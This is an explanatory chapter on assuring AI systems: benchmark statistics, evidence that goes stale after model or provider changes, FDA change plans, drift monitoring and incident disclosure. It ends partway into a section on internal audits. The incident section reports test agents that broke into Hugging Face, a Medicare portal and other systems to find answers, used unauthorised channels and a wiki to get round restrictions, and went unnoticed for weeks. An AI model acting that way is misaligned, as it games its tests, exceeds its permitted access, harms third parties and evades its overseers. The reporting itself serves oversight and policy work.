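OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings in its own products because those match real use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both results, which it describes as answers to two different questions. The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 80% with the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But Astra leads by 100% to 97.72% in the ARC Prize results table, whose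 figures appear to come from adapted harnesses where both kinds of result exist.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but its argument is the better one for assurance. The hospital needs to know how the model performs in the software it will be used with, which may match neither harness. If that software deletes old messages to save money, a score from a harness with good memory could greatly overstate how well the model will perform there.

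### Whether the difference is larger than chance

If the 500 exam questions are independent, the standard error of an 80% score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 percentage points either way. The margin treats the 500 questions as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones. In its report AI 800-3, NIST calls accuracy on such a pool "generalized accuracy" and distinguishes it from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. A hospital that cared only about these 500 questions would have no sampling error from the choice of questions. Patients' real questions are a different pool, however, so the margin doesn't cover them.

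Now suppose a second model scores 77% on the same questions. If testers treat the two scores as separate samples, the margin on the three-point difference is about 5.1 points, so the difference could easily be luck. But both models faced the same questions, and comparing them question by question removes most of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. Say both models answer 375 questions correctly, only the first answers another 25, and only the second answers another 10. They differ on 35 questions, or 7%, and the standard error of the difference is

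√((0.07 − 0.03²) / 500) = 0.0118.

The margin of error falls to 2.3 points, so chance would not readily explain the first model's three-point lead. Pairing reduces the margin less if the models succeed on different questions. If the first model alone answered 60 questions correctly and the second alone answered 45, the lead would still be three points, but the margin would be 4.0 points.

Related questions widen the margin of error. If the exam consists of 100 patient histories with five questions each, a model that misreads a history may get all five wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same history, the 500 questions carry as much information as 167 independent ones, and the margin on the 80% score grows from 3.5 points to 6.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for paired and clustered comparisons. According to *evalci* (2026), a description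 of software that applies such methods, correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones, and two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller recommends sampling several answers to each question, which reduces the variation between runs but doesn't make up for having few questions.

Comparing more models creates more chances for a false result. Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and testers accepted a 5% risk of error for each pair, they would find 0.75 false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects and concludes that ranking claims hold up only when the analysis pairs the models' results on each question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

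Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Published margins of error may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of 3.5 points should be between 5.8 and 8.8 points.

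NIST recommends a more elaborate method, which estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each AI model. NIST demonstrated the method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and says the method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. That precision depends on the statistical model describing the data reasonably well.

### Whether scores predict performance in use

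Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document whose scope excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow it carefully and still have no method for getting from a score to a claim about use.

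The direct way to check that inference is to compare scores with what happens after release. When Williams and colleagues did this for ChatGPT, OpenAI's usual test set was little better than chance at predicting the direction of large changes in prohibited content. The result shows that a developer can routinely use a test set whose scores don't track what users experience. It doesn't show that benchmarks in general predict badly, because the prompts in this set were deliberately difficult.

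Bean and colleagues found that only 31.2% of papers made even a partial check by comparing their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Good studies are also hard to do because few models have both a benchmark score and a comparable record in use. With eight models, for example, a correlation of 0.7 between the two would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.94.

Users' reactions give a weaker kind of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, collected responses to GPT-6.2 Astra and found them mostly negative despite its high scores. Mowshowitz attributes this to the model struggling to work out what the user wanted, even though it solves extremely hard problems. People who post about a new model aren't a random sample of its users, but their complaint concerns an ability that a benchmark of clearly stated problems would hardly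 test.

NIST is trying to measure performance in settings closer to real use. Its ARIA pilot combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers under varied conditions, according to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The hospital can do something similar on a small scale by having pharmacists grade drafts written in reply to its past questions. By the formula for clean tests, 149 drafts in a row without a dangerous error would rule out a rate above one in 50. Checking ten models this way would take 1,490 drafts, but only 298 if the hospital first used the exam benchmark to pick the two most promising models.

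## Keeping evidence valid when the system or its surroundings change

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists have graded 149 drafts from a language model and found no dangerous error. This result rules out an error rate above one in 50 for one model, with one prompt, answering the kinds of questions patients sent before the test. If the model, the prompt or the kinds of questions change, the hospital has to decide which evidence still counts.

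### Which changes void which evidence

| Change | Evidence it usually voids | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, including fine-tuning on a small extra data set | Test results for the old model; leakage checks, until someone repeats them with the new data | Checks on the old data; the hospital's requirements |
| A new prompt | Test results for the drafts | Records of how the developer trained the model |
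| A new tool, such as web search | Tests of the whole system; red-teaming; any analysis of what the model can reach | Benchmark scores for the model on its own |
| A silent update by the provider | Potentially every test result | The test questions and marking rules, which the hospital can use again |
| New users, such as parents asking about children's doses | Validation; failure rates measured on the old mix of questions | Checks against requirements that haven't changed |

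An agent can also change without anyone editing it. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating agents, gives the examples of a memory that fills with outdated assumptions and a tool whose output changes meaning without notice. Tests that began with an empty memory may be weak evidence of how the agent behaves six months later.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register to track this. For each piece of evidence, the hospital records the configuration tested, an expiry date, and how strongly the evidence depends on each component. A major change to the model would void the 149 graded drafts, and the claim about dangerous errors would go back to "unresolved". A minor change would require a retest by a deadline, and a patch would only require someone to confirm that the evidence still holds. A record of which staff can open patients' messages doesn't depend on the model, so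 it would remain valid after any of these changes.

The size of a change is hard to judge before testing it. Two settings in the test software nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and an engineer might well have logged them as a patch. Srivastava also does not say how to treat many small patches whose effects add up.

### Updates by the provider

A hospital that uses a model over the internet may not know that the model has changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, studied this by asking models from five providers whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while varying the founder's name and university. On the main pitch, every model favoured founders from elite universities.

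Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name, so Facchini repeated the 5,400 calls. The premium for an elite university had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the overall pattern of nine measured effects had changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). However, no single effect passed the strictest test, and the 2025 software had not recorded which version answered. The study is reasonable evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show what changed.

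Checking the version label on each reply may not be enough to detect a change in a model's behavior. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the expected label in every call in September and October 2026, yet its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks. Facchini ran only one repeat per model, so some of that rise could be variation between runs.

When a provider replaces a model, an old bias can persist in a different form. DeepSeek's 2025 model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its 2026 successor reduced that difference to about €9,000, but the gap between the two groups' funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Someone who checked only the amounts would wrongly conclude that the bias had shrunk.

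Providers announce some changes, with stated notice periods ranging from zero to six months. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider's policy was to give six months' notice, but it gave three. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. A hospital can avoid the problem by running a model whose weights it holds, but then it has to pay for the hardware and staff.

### Tying evidence to a version

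*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying each assurance claim to a versioned workflow instead of a model name. The simplest way to start is to record the data, code, settings and random seed that produced the model. This takes little effort if software writes the record during training. But an outsider who doubts the record can only confirm it by repeating the training, which is very expensive for a large model. Even then, the weights can differ slightly if the chips do their arithmetic in a different order.

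A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, identifies a file with much less work. Changing one number among billions changes the fingerprint, and if the hashing method is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A computer that processes one gigabyte a second can fingerprint it in under two and a half minutes. Developers can fingerprint training data too, which lets an auditor confirm later that nobody has swapped the files. Facchini's prompt files had the same fingerprint in both years, so the prompts can't explain the change in GPT-4.1. But customers can't fingerprint weights on somebody else's server, and the same weights can behave differently behind a new safety filter.

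A signed inventory lists the system's components, such as the base model, data sets, prompts, software libraries and tools, with a version and fingerprint for each. The digital signature shows who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since. Software companies already use such lists, known as bills of materials. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) cites a proposal to extend them to retraining and to agents. Most of the effort goes into keeping the list current. The signature doesn't prove that the list is complete, so if an engineer adds a tool and forgets to record it, the inventory will still look valid.

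None of this proves that the tested model is the one answering the hospital's questions. The provider needs attestation to show that. In the hardware version, a processor computes a fingerprint of the software and weights as it loads them. It then uses a protected secret key to sign the fingerprint along with a random number that the hospital has just sent, which prevents the provider from reusing an old signed fingerprint. If the signed fingerprint matches the one in the test report, the hospital has good evidence that this machine loaded the tested version.

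The provider has to buy suitable processors, accept some loss of speed and publish new fingerprints after every update. The hospital has to trust the chip's maker. It also needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested machine, because otherwise the provider could send the hospital's questions to another machine. Even perfect attestation proves only which model is running, not whether it is any good. Kotevska and colleagues similarly argue that protected hardware preserves privacy only in part, because it limits what its operator can see during a computation but not what the model may later disclose.

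A zero-knowledge proof is a purely cryptographic alternative, so the hospital doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The proof can show that an answer came from a model with a given fingerprint without revealing the weights. But computing it takes far more work than producing the answer, so it suits occasional checks better than checking every reply.

### Change plans agreed in advance

These methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether the new version is acceptable. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve planned changes along with the device, through a predetermined change control plan.

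The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts, and the August 2025 version keeps the same structure. For the X-ray triage tool, the description of modifications might say that the company will retrain the model every six months on new images from the same five hospitals. The modification protocol would specify how the company collects and labels the images, which test set it keeps separate, and what performance the retrained model must reach, such as flagging at least 95% of collapsed lungs. The impact assessment would list the risks, such as a retrained model improving overall but getting worse on images from portable machines, and explain how the protocol addresses each one.

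If the retrained model fits the description and passes every step of the protocol, the company documents the change and releases the model without asking the FDA again. If the model misses a pass mark, the company can keep the old version or apply for new permission. Releasing the failed model would generally make the device illegal to sell. A plan can include automatic software updates, but only if it specifies them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or new uses.

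The US company IMVARIA used a plan to update Fibresolve, which reads chest CT scans for a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required evidence that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse at finding patients with the disease. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The new version found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, and the old version found 34. The new version's rate was 3.6 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1), so the update passed easily.

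A ten-point margin is generous for a device that found only 41% of cases, since a loss of that size would cut the number it finds by almost a quarter. Comparing versions also doesn't reveal weaknesses they share. Both versions had a sensitivity of only 11.8% among patients whose lung capacity was still fairly normal.

Fibresolve's makers did compare the update with the version the FDA originally authorised, which is an important safeguard. If a company compared each update only with the previous one and tolerated a two-point loss each time, performance could fall by ten points over five updates. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar safeguard into software for managing such plans. In the paper's test on sepsis data, an update's sensitivity was 70.2%, well above the minimum of 66%. The software still sent the update for clinical review because its sensitivity was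 more than 1.5 points below a fixed reference of 72.3%. The researchers had engineered the decline to trigger this rule, so the test shows that the rule works as written but doesn't establish that 1.5 points is the right limit.

The EU's AI Act also doesn't require a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider defined in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

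### Monitoring with known outcomes

A device can also perform worse because its patients have changed. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's reporting system doesn't count gradual decline as an adverse event, so somebody has to look for it.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool to classify skin lesions, and biopsies reveal the right answer for 20 lesions a week. The tool has been right 90% of the time, but its accuracy suddenly falls to 85%. The clinic wants an 80% chance of noticing (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needs

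n = [(1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 316

labelled cases, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. At 20 a week, that takes 16 weeks. If the tool classifies 200 lesions a week in total, it will make about 160 extra mistakes in that time.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labelled cases needed | Weeks at 20 a week | Weeks at 100 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
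| 80% | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| 85% | 316 | 16 | 4 |
| 88% | 1,856 | 93 | 19 |

The real delay is usually longer because biopsy results take time to arrive and the original 90% was an estimate. Doctors also mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so the 20 labelled cases aren't a random sample. If the clinic instead tests each week's results separately, 16 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm risk, will produce at least one false alarm 56% of the time. Methods designed for repeated checks, such as cumulative-sum charts, set stricter limits to allow for this.

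The wait is longer for rare conditions. The five hospitals see about 400 collapsed lungs a year, so they would need about 20 weeks to collect the 157 cases required to detect a fall from 96% to 91% in the share that the triage tool flags. They would also have to find out about every collapsed lung that the tool missed. When a tool predicts an event, a correct warning may look like a false alarm because it led to treatment that prevented the event.

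The clinic can detect a change in the software much sooner than a change in the patients. It can keep images of several hundred lesions with known diagnoses and rerun the tool on them after any suspected update. The rerun may take less than an hour, but it can't detect a change in the patients.

### Monitoring without outcomes

When the right answers arrive late or never, a team can still monitor the inputs for distribution shift. Afdideh and colleagues tested such an alarm on patient records from two hospitals. It compared 34 features of new patients with those of a reference group from Hospital A. With batches of 100 patients or fewer, the alarm never went off for patients from Hospital B. It went off for 11% of batches of 200 and for every batch of 500. It never went off for new patients from Hospital A, but with only 100 batches of each size, the false-alarm rate could still be as high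 as about 3%.

The alarm's threshold was probably too high. With batches of 100, almost every Hospital B batch already scored higher than every Hospital A batch, so a lower threshold would have separated the two hospitals with 100 patients instead of 500. But it is hard to choose that threshold before seeing any data from Hospital B. The delay also depends on how busy the hospital is. An intensive care unit would need 25 weeks to collect 500 patients if it admitted 20 a week, but only two weeks if it admitted 250.

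A change in the inputs may be harmless. A new X-ray machine can alter every image slightly without affecting the tool's accuracy. Concept drift, where the inputs look the same but the right answers change, is more dangerous. For example, if pathologists adopt a stricter definition of melanoma, the same photographs will need different labels. AEGIS doesn't try to detect this directly. It also checks each feature separately, so it could miss a shift in a hospital's older patients from mostly women to mostly men if the overall age and sex distributions stayed the same.

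An input alarm is therefore most useful for deciding when to pay for labels. If its alarm goes off, the skin clinic could ask specialists to label 100 recent cases a week and have a good chance of detecting a five-point fall within four weeks instead of 16.

### Proposals for continuous assurance

Several proposals from 2026 would combine version records and monitoring so that assurance continues for as long as the system is in use. Lupo and colleagues take the idea from cyber security, where companies monitor their defences continuously instead of inspecting them occasionally. In their framework, Trustworthy AI Posture, an organisation starts with a claim, for instance that a system protects personal data. It splits the claim into objectives and gives each one a source of evidence and a threshold. Software compares the evidence with the thresholds on a schedule or after a change, and reports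 a pass or a fail. It then combines the results for each system, and then for the whole organisation.

To test their framework, Trustworthy AI Posture, Lupo and colleagues scored it and 13 existing audit and assurance frameworks from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit. Only Trustworthy AI Posture reached level 4 on all three. They designed both the scale and the framework, so this mainly shows that the framework has the features they were looking for. They also applied it to one of the Australian government's AI guardrails in a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. This shows that the method can be carried out, but not that it catches failures an annual review would miss.

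Constant checking produces false alarms. An organisation that checks 200 claims every day, each with a 1% risk of a false alarm, will get two a day on average. Combining results can also hide detail. Srivastava refuses to merge findings into a score, so that strong evidence on one point can't make up for missing evidence on another. Trustworthy AI Posture keeps a trail back to the evidence, which reduces this danger if people follow it.

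Proposals also differ on what should trigger a new check. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) proposes measuring how fast each kind of evidence goes out of date and setting the interval accordingly. That suits slow changes in a population, but providers change models abruptly. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so from that day test results for the older model no longer described what those customers received. Srivastava's register uses both expiry dates and triggers, which seems the better design. Brundage and colleagues similarly want important changes to flag or downgrade certificates automatically, though they warn auditors against overreacting to small changes.

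For assurance cases, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends arguing that each new version is as safe as the previous one. Unless each version is also compared with a fixed reference, this would allow the same gradual decline as a badly designed change plan. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using evidence gathered during use to strengthen or invalidate the claims in the case, but says researchers still need to develop the rules for this.

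Field evidence for these proposals is scarce. Srivastava has tried R-BED only on an invented customer-refund agent and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. AEGIS has the best data, from more than 20,000 patients in the sepsis study alone, but the data came from past records, and no hospital relied on its decisions.

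## Sharing information about systems and their failures

A developer can detect its own system's failures through monitoring, but customers, regulators and rival companies usually learn of them only if the developer tells them or someone outside notices the damage. In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into other organisations' computer systems, and some of those organisations did not find out for weeks or months.

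### Who receives what

| Recipient | What it receives | What it can check | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Model cards, system cards, safety frameworks | Whether the developer reports the tests it promised; whether public benchmarks give similar scores | Training data, most raw results, models used only inside the company |
| Customers | Technical documents, alerts about their own use | Whether their own system misbehaved | Failures at other customers |
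| Regulators | Incident reports and risk summaries | Whether the developer's account fits its published promises | Events that the developer missed or that fall below the legal threshold |
| Rival developers | Public posts, meetings | Whether their own systems have the same weakness | Details withheld for commercial or security reasons |
| Incident databases | News stories, submitted reports | Whether something similar has happened before | Unreported events, and so the true frequency |

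A model card is a short document that gives a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Frontier developers now publish longer system cards, which also describe the safeguards around the model. Their safety frameworks set out which dangers they test for and how they will respond to the results. If a developer commits to a test in its framework but gives no result in the system card, a reader can ask why. But the reader can't tell whether the developer ran a reported test well, or ran it several times and published only the best result.

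System cards also don't cover every model. Anthropic publishes one with each model release and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). A model that a company never releases would not normally get a system card. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran mainly on such a model.

Customers can receive more specific information. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. A hospital could use it to learn that its agent had tried to delete patient records. OpenAI warns that a flag means only that the actions need review, and that the monitoring can miss problems. The hospital's alerts cover only its own projects, so they wouldn't reveal that the same agent had deleted records at another hospital.

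Anyone can search an incident database, but the entries are only as reliable as their sources. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to summarise news coverage, has at least two entries on OpenAI's July incident. One, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), attributes the hacking to ChatGPT, although an internal research model was mainly responsible. The other, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), describes breaches at other companies but adds that no agents left OpenAI's network. Anyone counting entries would count these events more than once, and a reader relying on the second summary could misunderstand what happened.

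### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as the wages they pay data workers. The average was 37 out of 100 in October 2023 (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). It rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models after release.

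The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the decline, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others stricter, and scored four companies for the first time. Without xAI and Midjourney, two of the newly scored companies, the average would still be only about 45. The index also measures only whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true or useful.

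Some information now reaches governments or business partners but not the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviews 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, and that progress in publicly documenting models' effects is uneven.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and two days later the company disclosed that its own agents were responsible. They had been taking a cybersecurity test and were looking for answers outside it.

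OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May activity was. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not using such monitoring on these tests.

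*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the access until Anthropic told them, according to *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (Xinhua, 2026).

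In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case after a wider search of about 481 million transcripts (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own by early August. In October, Anthropic published less serious cases, some of which involved US government websites. It notified each agency but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore can't check these accounts with the organisations.

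The Australian case took much longer to disclose. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days after that.

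The email arrived on 10 September at an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken too long to reveal the breach. The government also delayed, but for much less time than OpenAI.

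In another case, independent researchers called the Nightingale collective were the first to disclose, in early September, that OpenAI agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board. The wiki's moderators had been deleting the agents' pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped soon after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as evidence that staff already knew. OpenAI later explained that it had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident but the wiki case as misalignment, meaning that a model had acted in ways its developer did not intend. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company distinguished the two because the break-in had affected the security of OpenAI and third parties. The wiki's moderators still had a practical reason to want to know who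 was posting the messages.

Under the disclosure procedure OpenAI announced on 16 September, any employee can flag a case and appeal to senior leaders if overruled. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases can take longer, though they generally involve third parties and may be the ones in which outsiders most need a prompt warning. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the procedure is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep a case to itself.

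By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. Most had happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Much of the list came from searching old records, so its growth doesn't show that agents were becoming less reliable.

### When the law requires a report

A legal duty to report usually works in five steps. Someone at the company notices an event and decides whether it meets the legal definition of an incident. If it does, a reporting deadline starts. The company sends an initial report to a named authority and may have to send more as it investigates. Finally, the authority decides what to publish, within legal limits. In California, the initial report must give the event's date, the reasons it qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether it involved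 internal use of the model.

The rules for developers of the most capable models differ as follows.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | Death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely the same events as in California |
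| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the EU's voluntary code of practice | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after learning of the incident |
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
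| What the public sees | No general duty to publish reports | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | Annual reports from the office |
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The Medicare breach shows how little these deadlines may help. Nobody was injured, so the breach would probably not have triggered either law. If it had, New York's deadline would have been 15 August and California's 27 August, counting from 12 August. Both dates are well before OpenAI's email, but OpenAI would have had to inform a state office, not Services Australia. The deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident, so they would not have shortened the first 54 days, and they might never start for a company that does not search its records.

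According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. The EU's list of harms is wider, and its code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the AI Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so it may not cover a model built only for internal use.

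A lower threshold would produce more reports to sort. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats this sorting as one of California's main decisions in implementing SB 53. It also urges the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Near misses and the obstacles to reporting them

Aviation has a separate channel for events that nearly caused harm. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report them to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes.

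A similar scheme for AI could collect warnings that current laws don't require anyone to report. OpenAI's team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. California's law would probably not have required a report, because no one had been hurt, but under such a scheme an engineer could have reported it to a neutral body. Other developers could then have checked their own test environments in June.

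Companies have a reason not to take part. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, describe incident sharing as a collective action problem, because each developer risks its reputation by reporting and cannot trust competitors to do the same. Suppose that five developers each have one failure a year. Reporting it costs a company 3 units in bad publicity and saves each of the other four 2 units. (The figures are invented.) If all five report, each gains

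4 × 2 − 3 = 5.

But each company saves 3 units by staying silent, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, nobody reports, so none of them gains anything.

Avin and colleagues suggest either making reports compulsory or letting companies disclose anonymously to a trusted third party. If anonymity cut the cost of reporting from 3 units to 0.5, staying silent would still be slightly more profitable. Letting only companies that report read the other reports would make reporting more profitable, because a silent company would save 0.5 units but lose 8. The third party would still have trouble telling a company with no failures from one that was hiding them. With so few frontier developers, it might also be easy to guess who had sent an anonymous report.

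Liability is another obstacle, since an injured person's lawyer could use a report as evidence. Aviation rules protect the person who reports, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Such protection should cover the act of reporting without excusing the harm, because otherwise a company could escape responsibility for harm by reporting it. California also lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they have to explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

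Competition law can discourage rivals from exchanging information directly. Avin and colleagues argue that using independent third parties avoids several of these competition concerns, and that common standards are safer if governments require them or companies develop them openly. The signatories of a September 2026 White House accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

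Security is the best reason to delay publication, because a detailed report could help someone repeat the attack. The usual practice in computer security is to warn the affected organisation privately, give it time to fix the weakness, and then publish the details. That can justify delaying publication, but it doesn't explain why Services Australia had to wait 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach.

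### Whether reports have changed practice

Anthropic's response to OpenAI's disclosure is the clearest example of one company learning from another. Anthropic began the review reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* because of that disclosure, and it encourages other laboratories to conduct similar reviews. The review led Anthropic to warn two organisations that had been unaware of the intrusions, and to suspend cybersecurity tests that might reach the public internet. OpenAI's disclosure was useful even though the faults differed. OpenAI's agents had broken through technical barriers, while Anthropic's models had used a connection left open by mistake.

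Outside pressure also changed how OpenAI discloses incidents, since it promised its new procedure in response to the wiki case. It has made technical changes too, including blocking live internet access during training and testing, and monitoring all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs. Those changes followed OpenAI's own incidents, so they are weaker evidence that companies learn from one another's reports.

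The incidents have also affected policy. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Australia set up a taskforce after the Medicare breach, and the breach also strengthened its government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

It is harder to tell whether companies routinely use incident reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, but only "if applicable". Through a voluntary reporting framework, the OECD asks companies whether they use incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. The companies describe their own practice, so a "yes" would be more convincing if the company named a report and the change that followed.

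## Assessing the development process: internal audit, maturity ratings and certification

In a process assessment, an assessor examines how a company chose a problem, collected data, tested its model and decided to release it. The assessor interviews staff and reads records, and so can check what the company says about itself, for example when it tells the OECD that it learns from incident reports. The result is a report, a grade or a certificate.

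### An internal audit in five stages

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed an internal audit procedure that much later work builds on. Before a product launches, a dedicated team of employees checks it against the company's declared principles, such as fairness and privacy. The team gathers the documents from every stage into a "design history file", an idea borrowed from medical-device law, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

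| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
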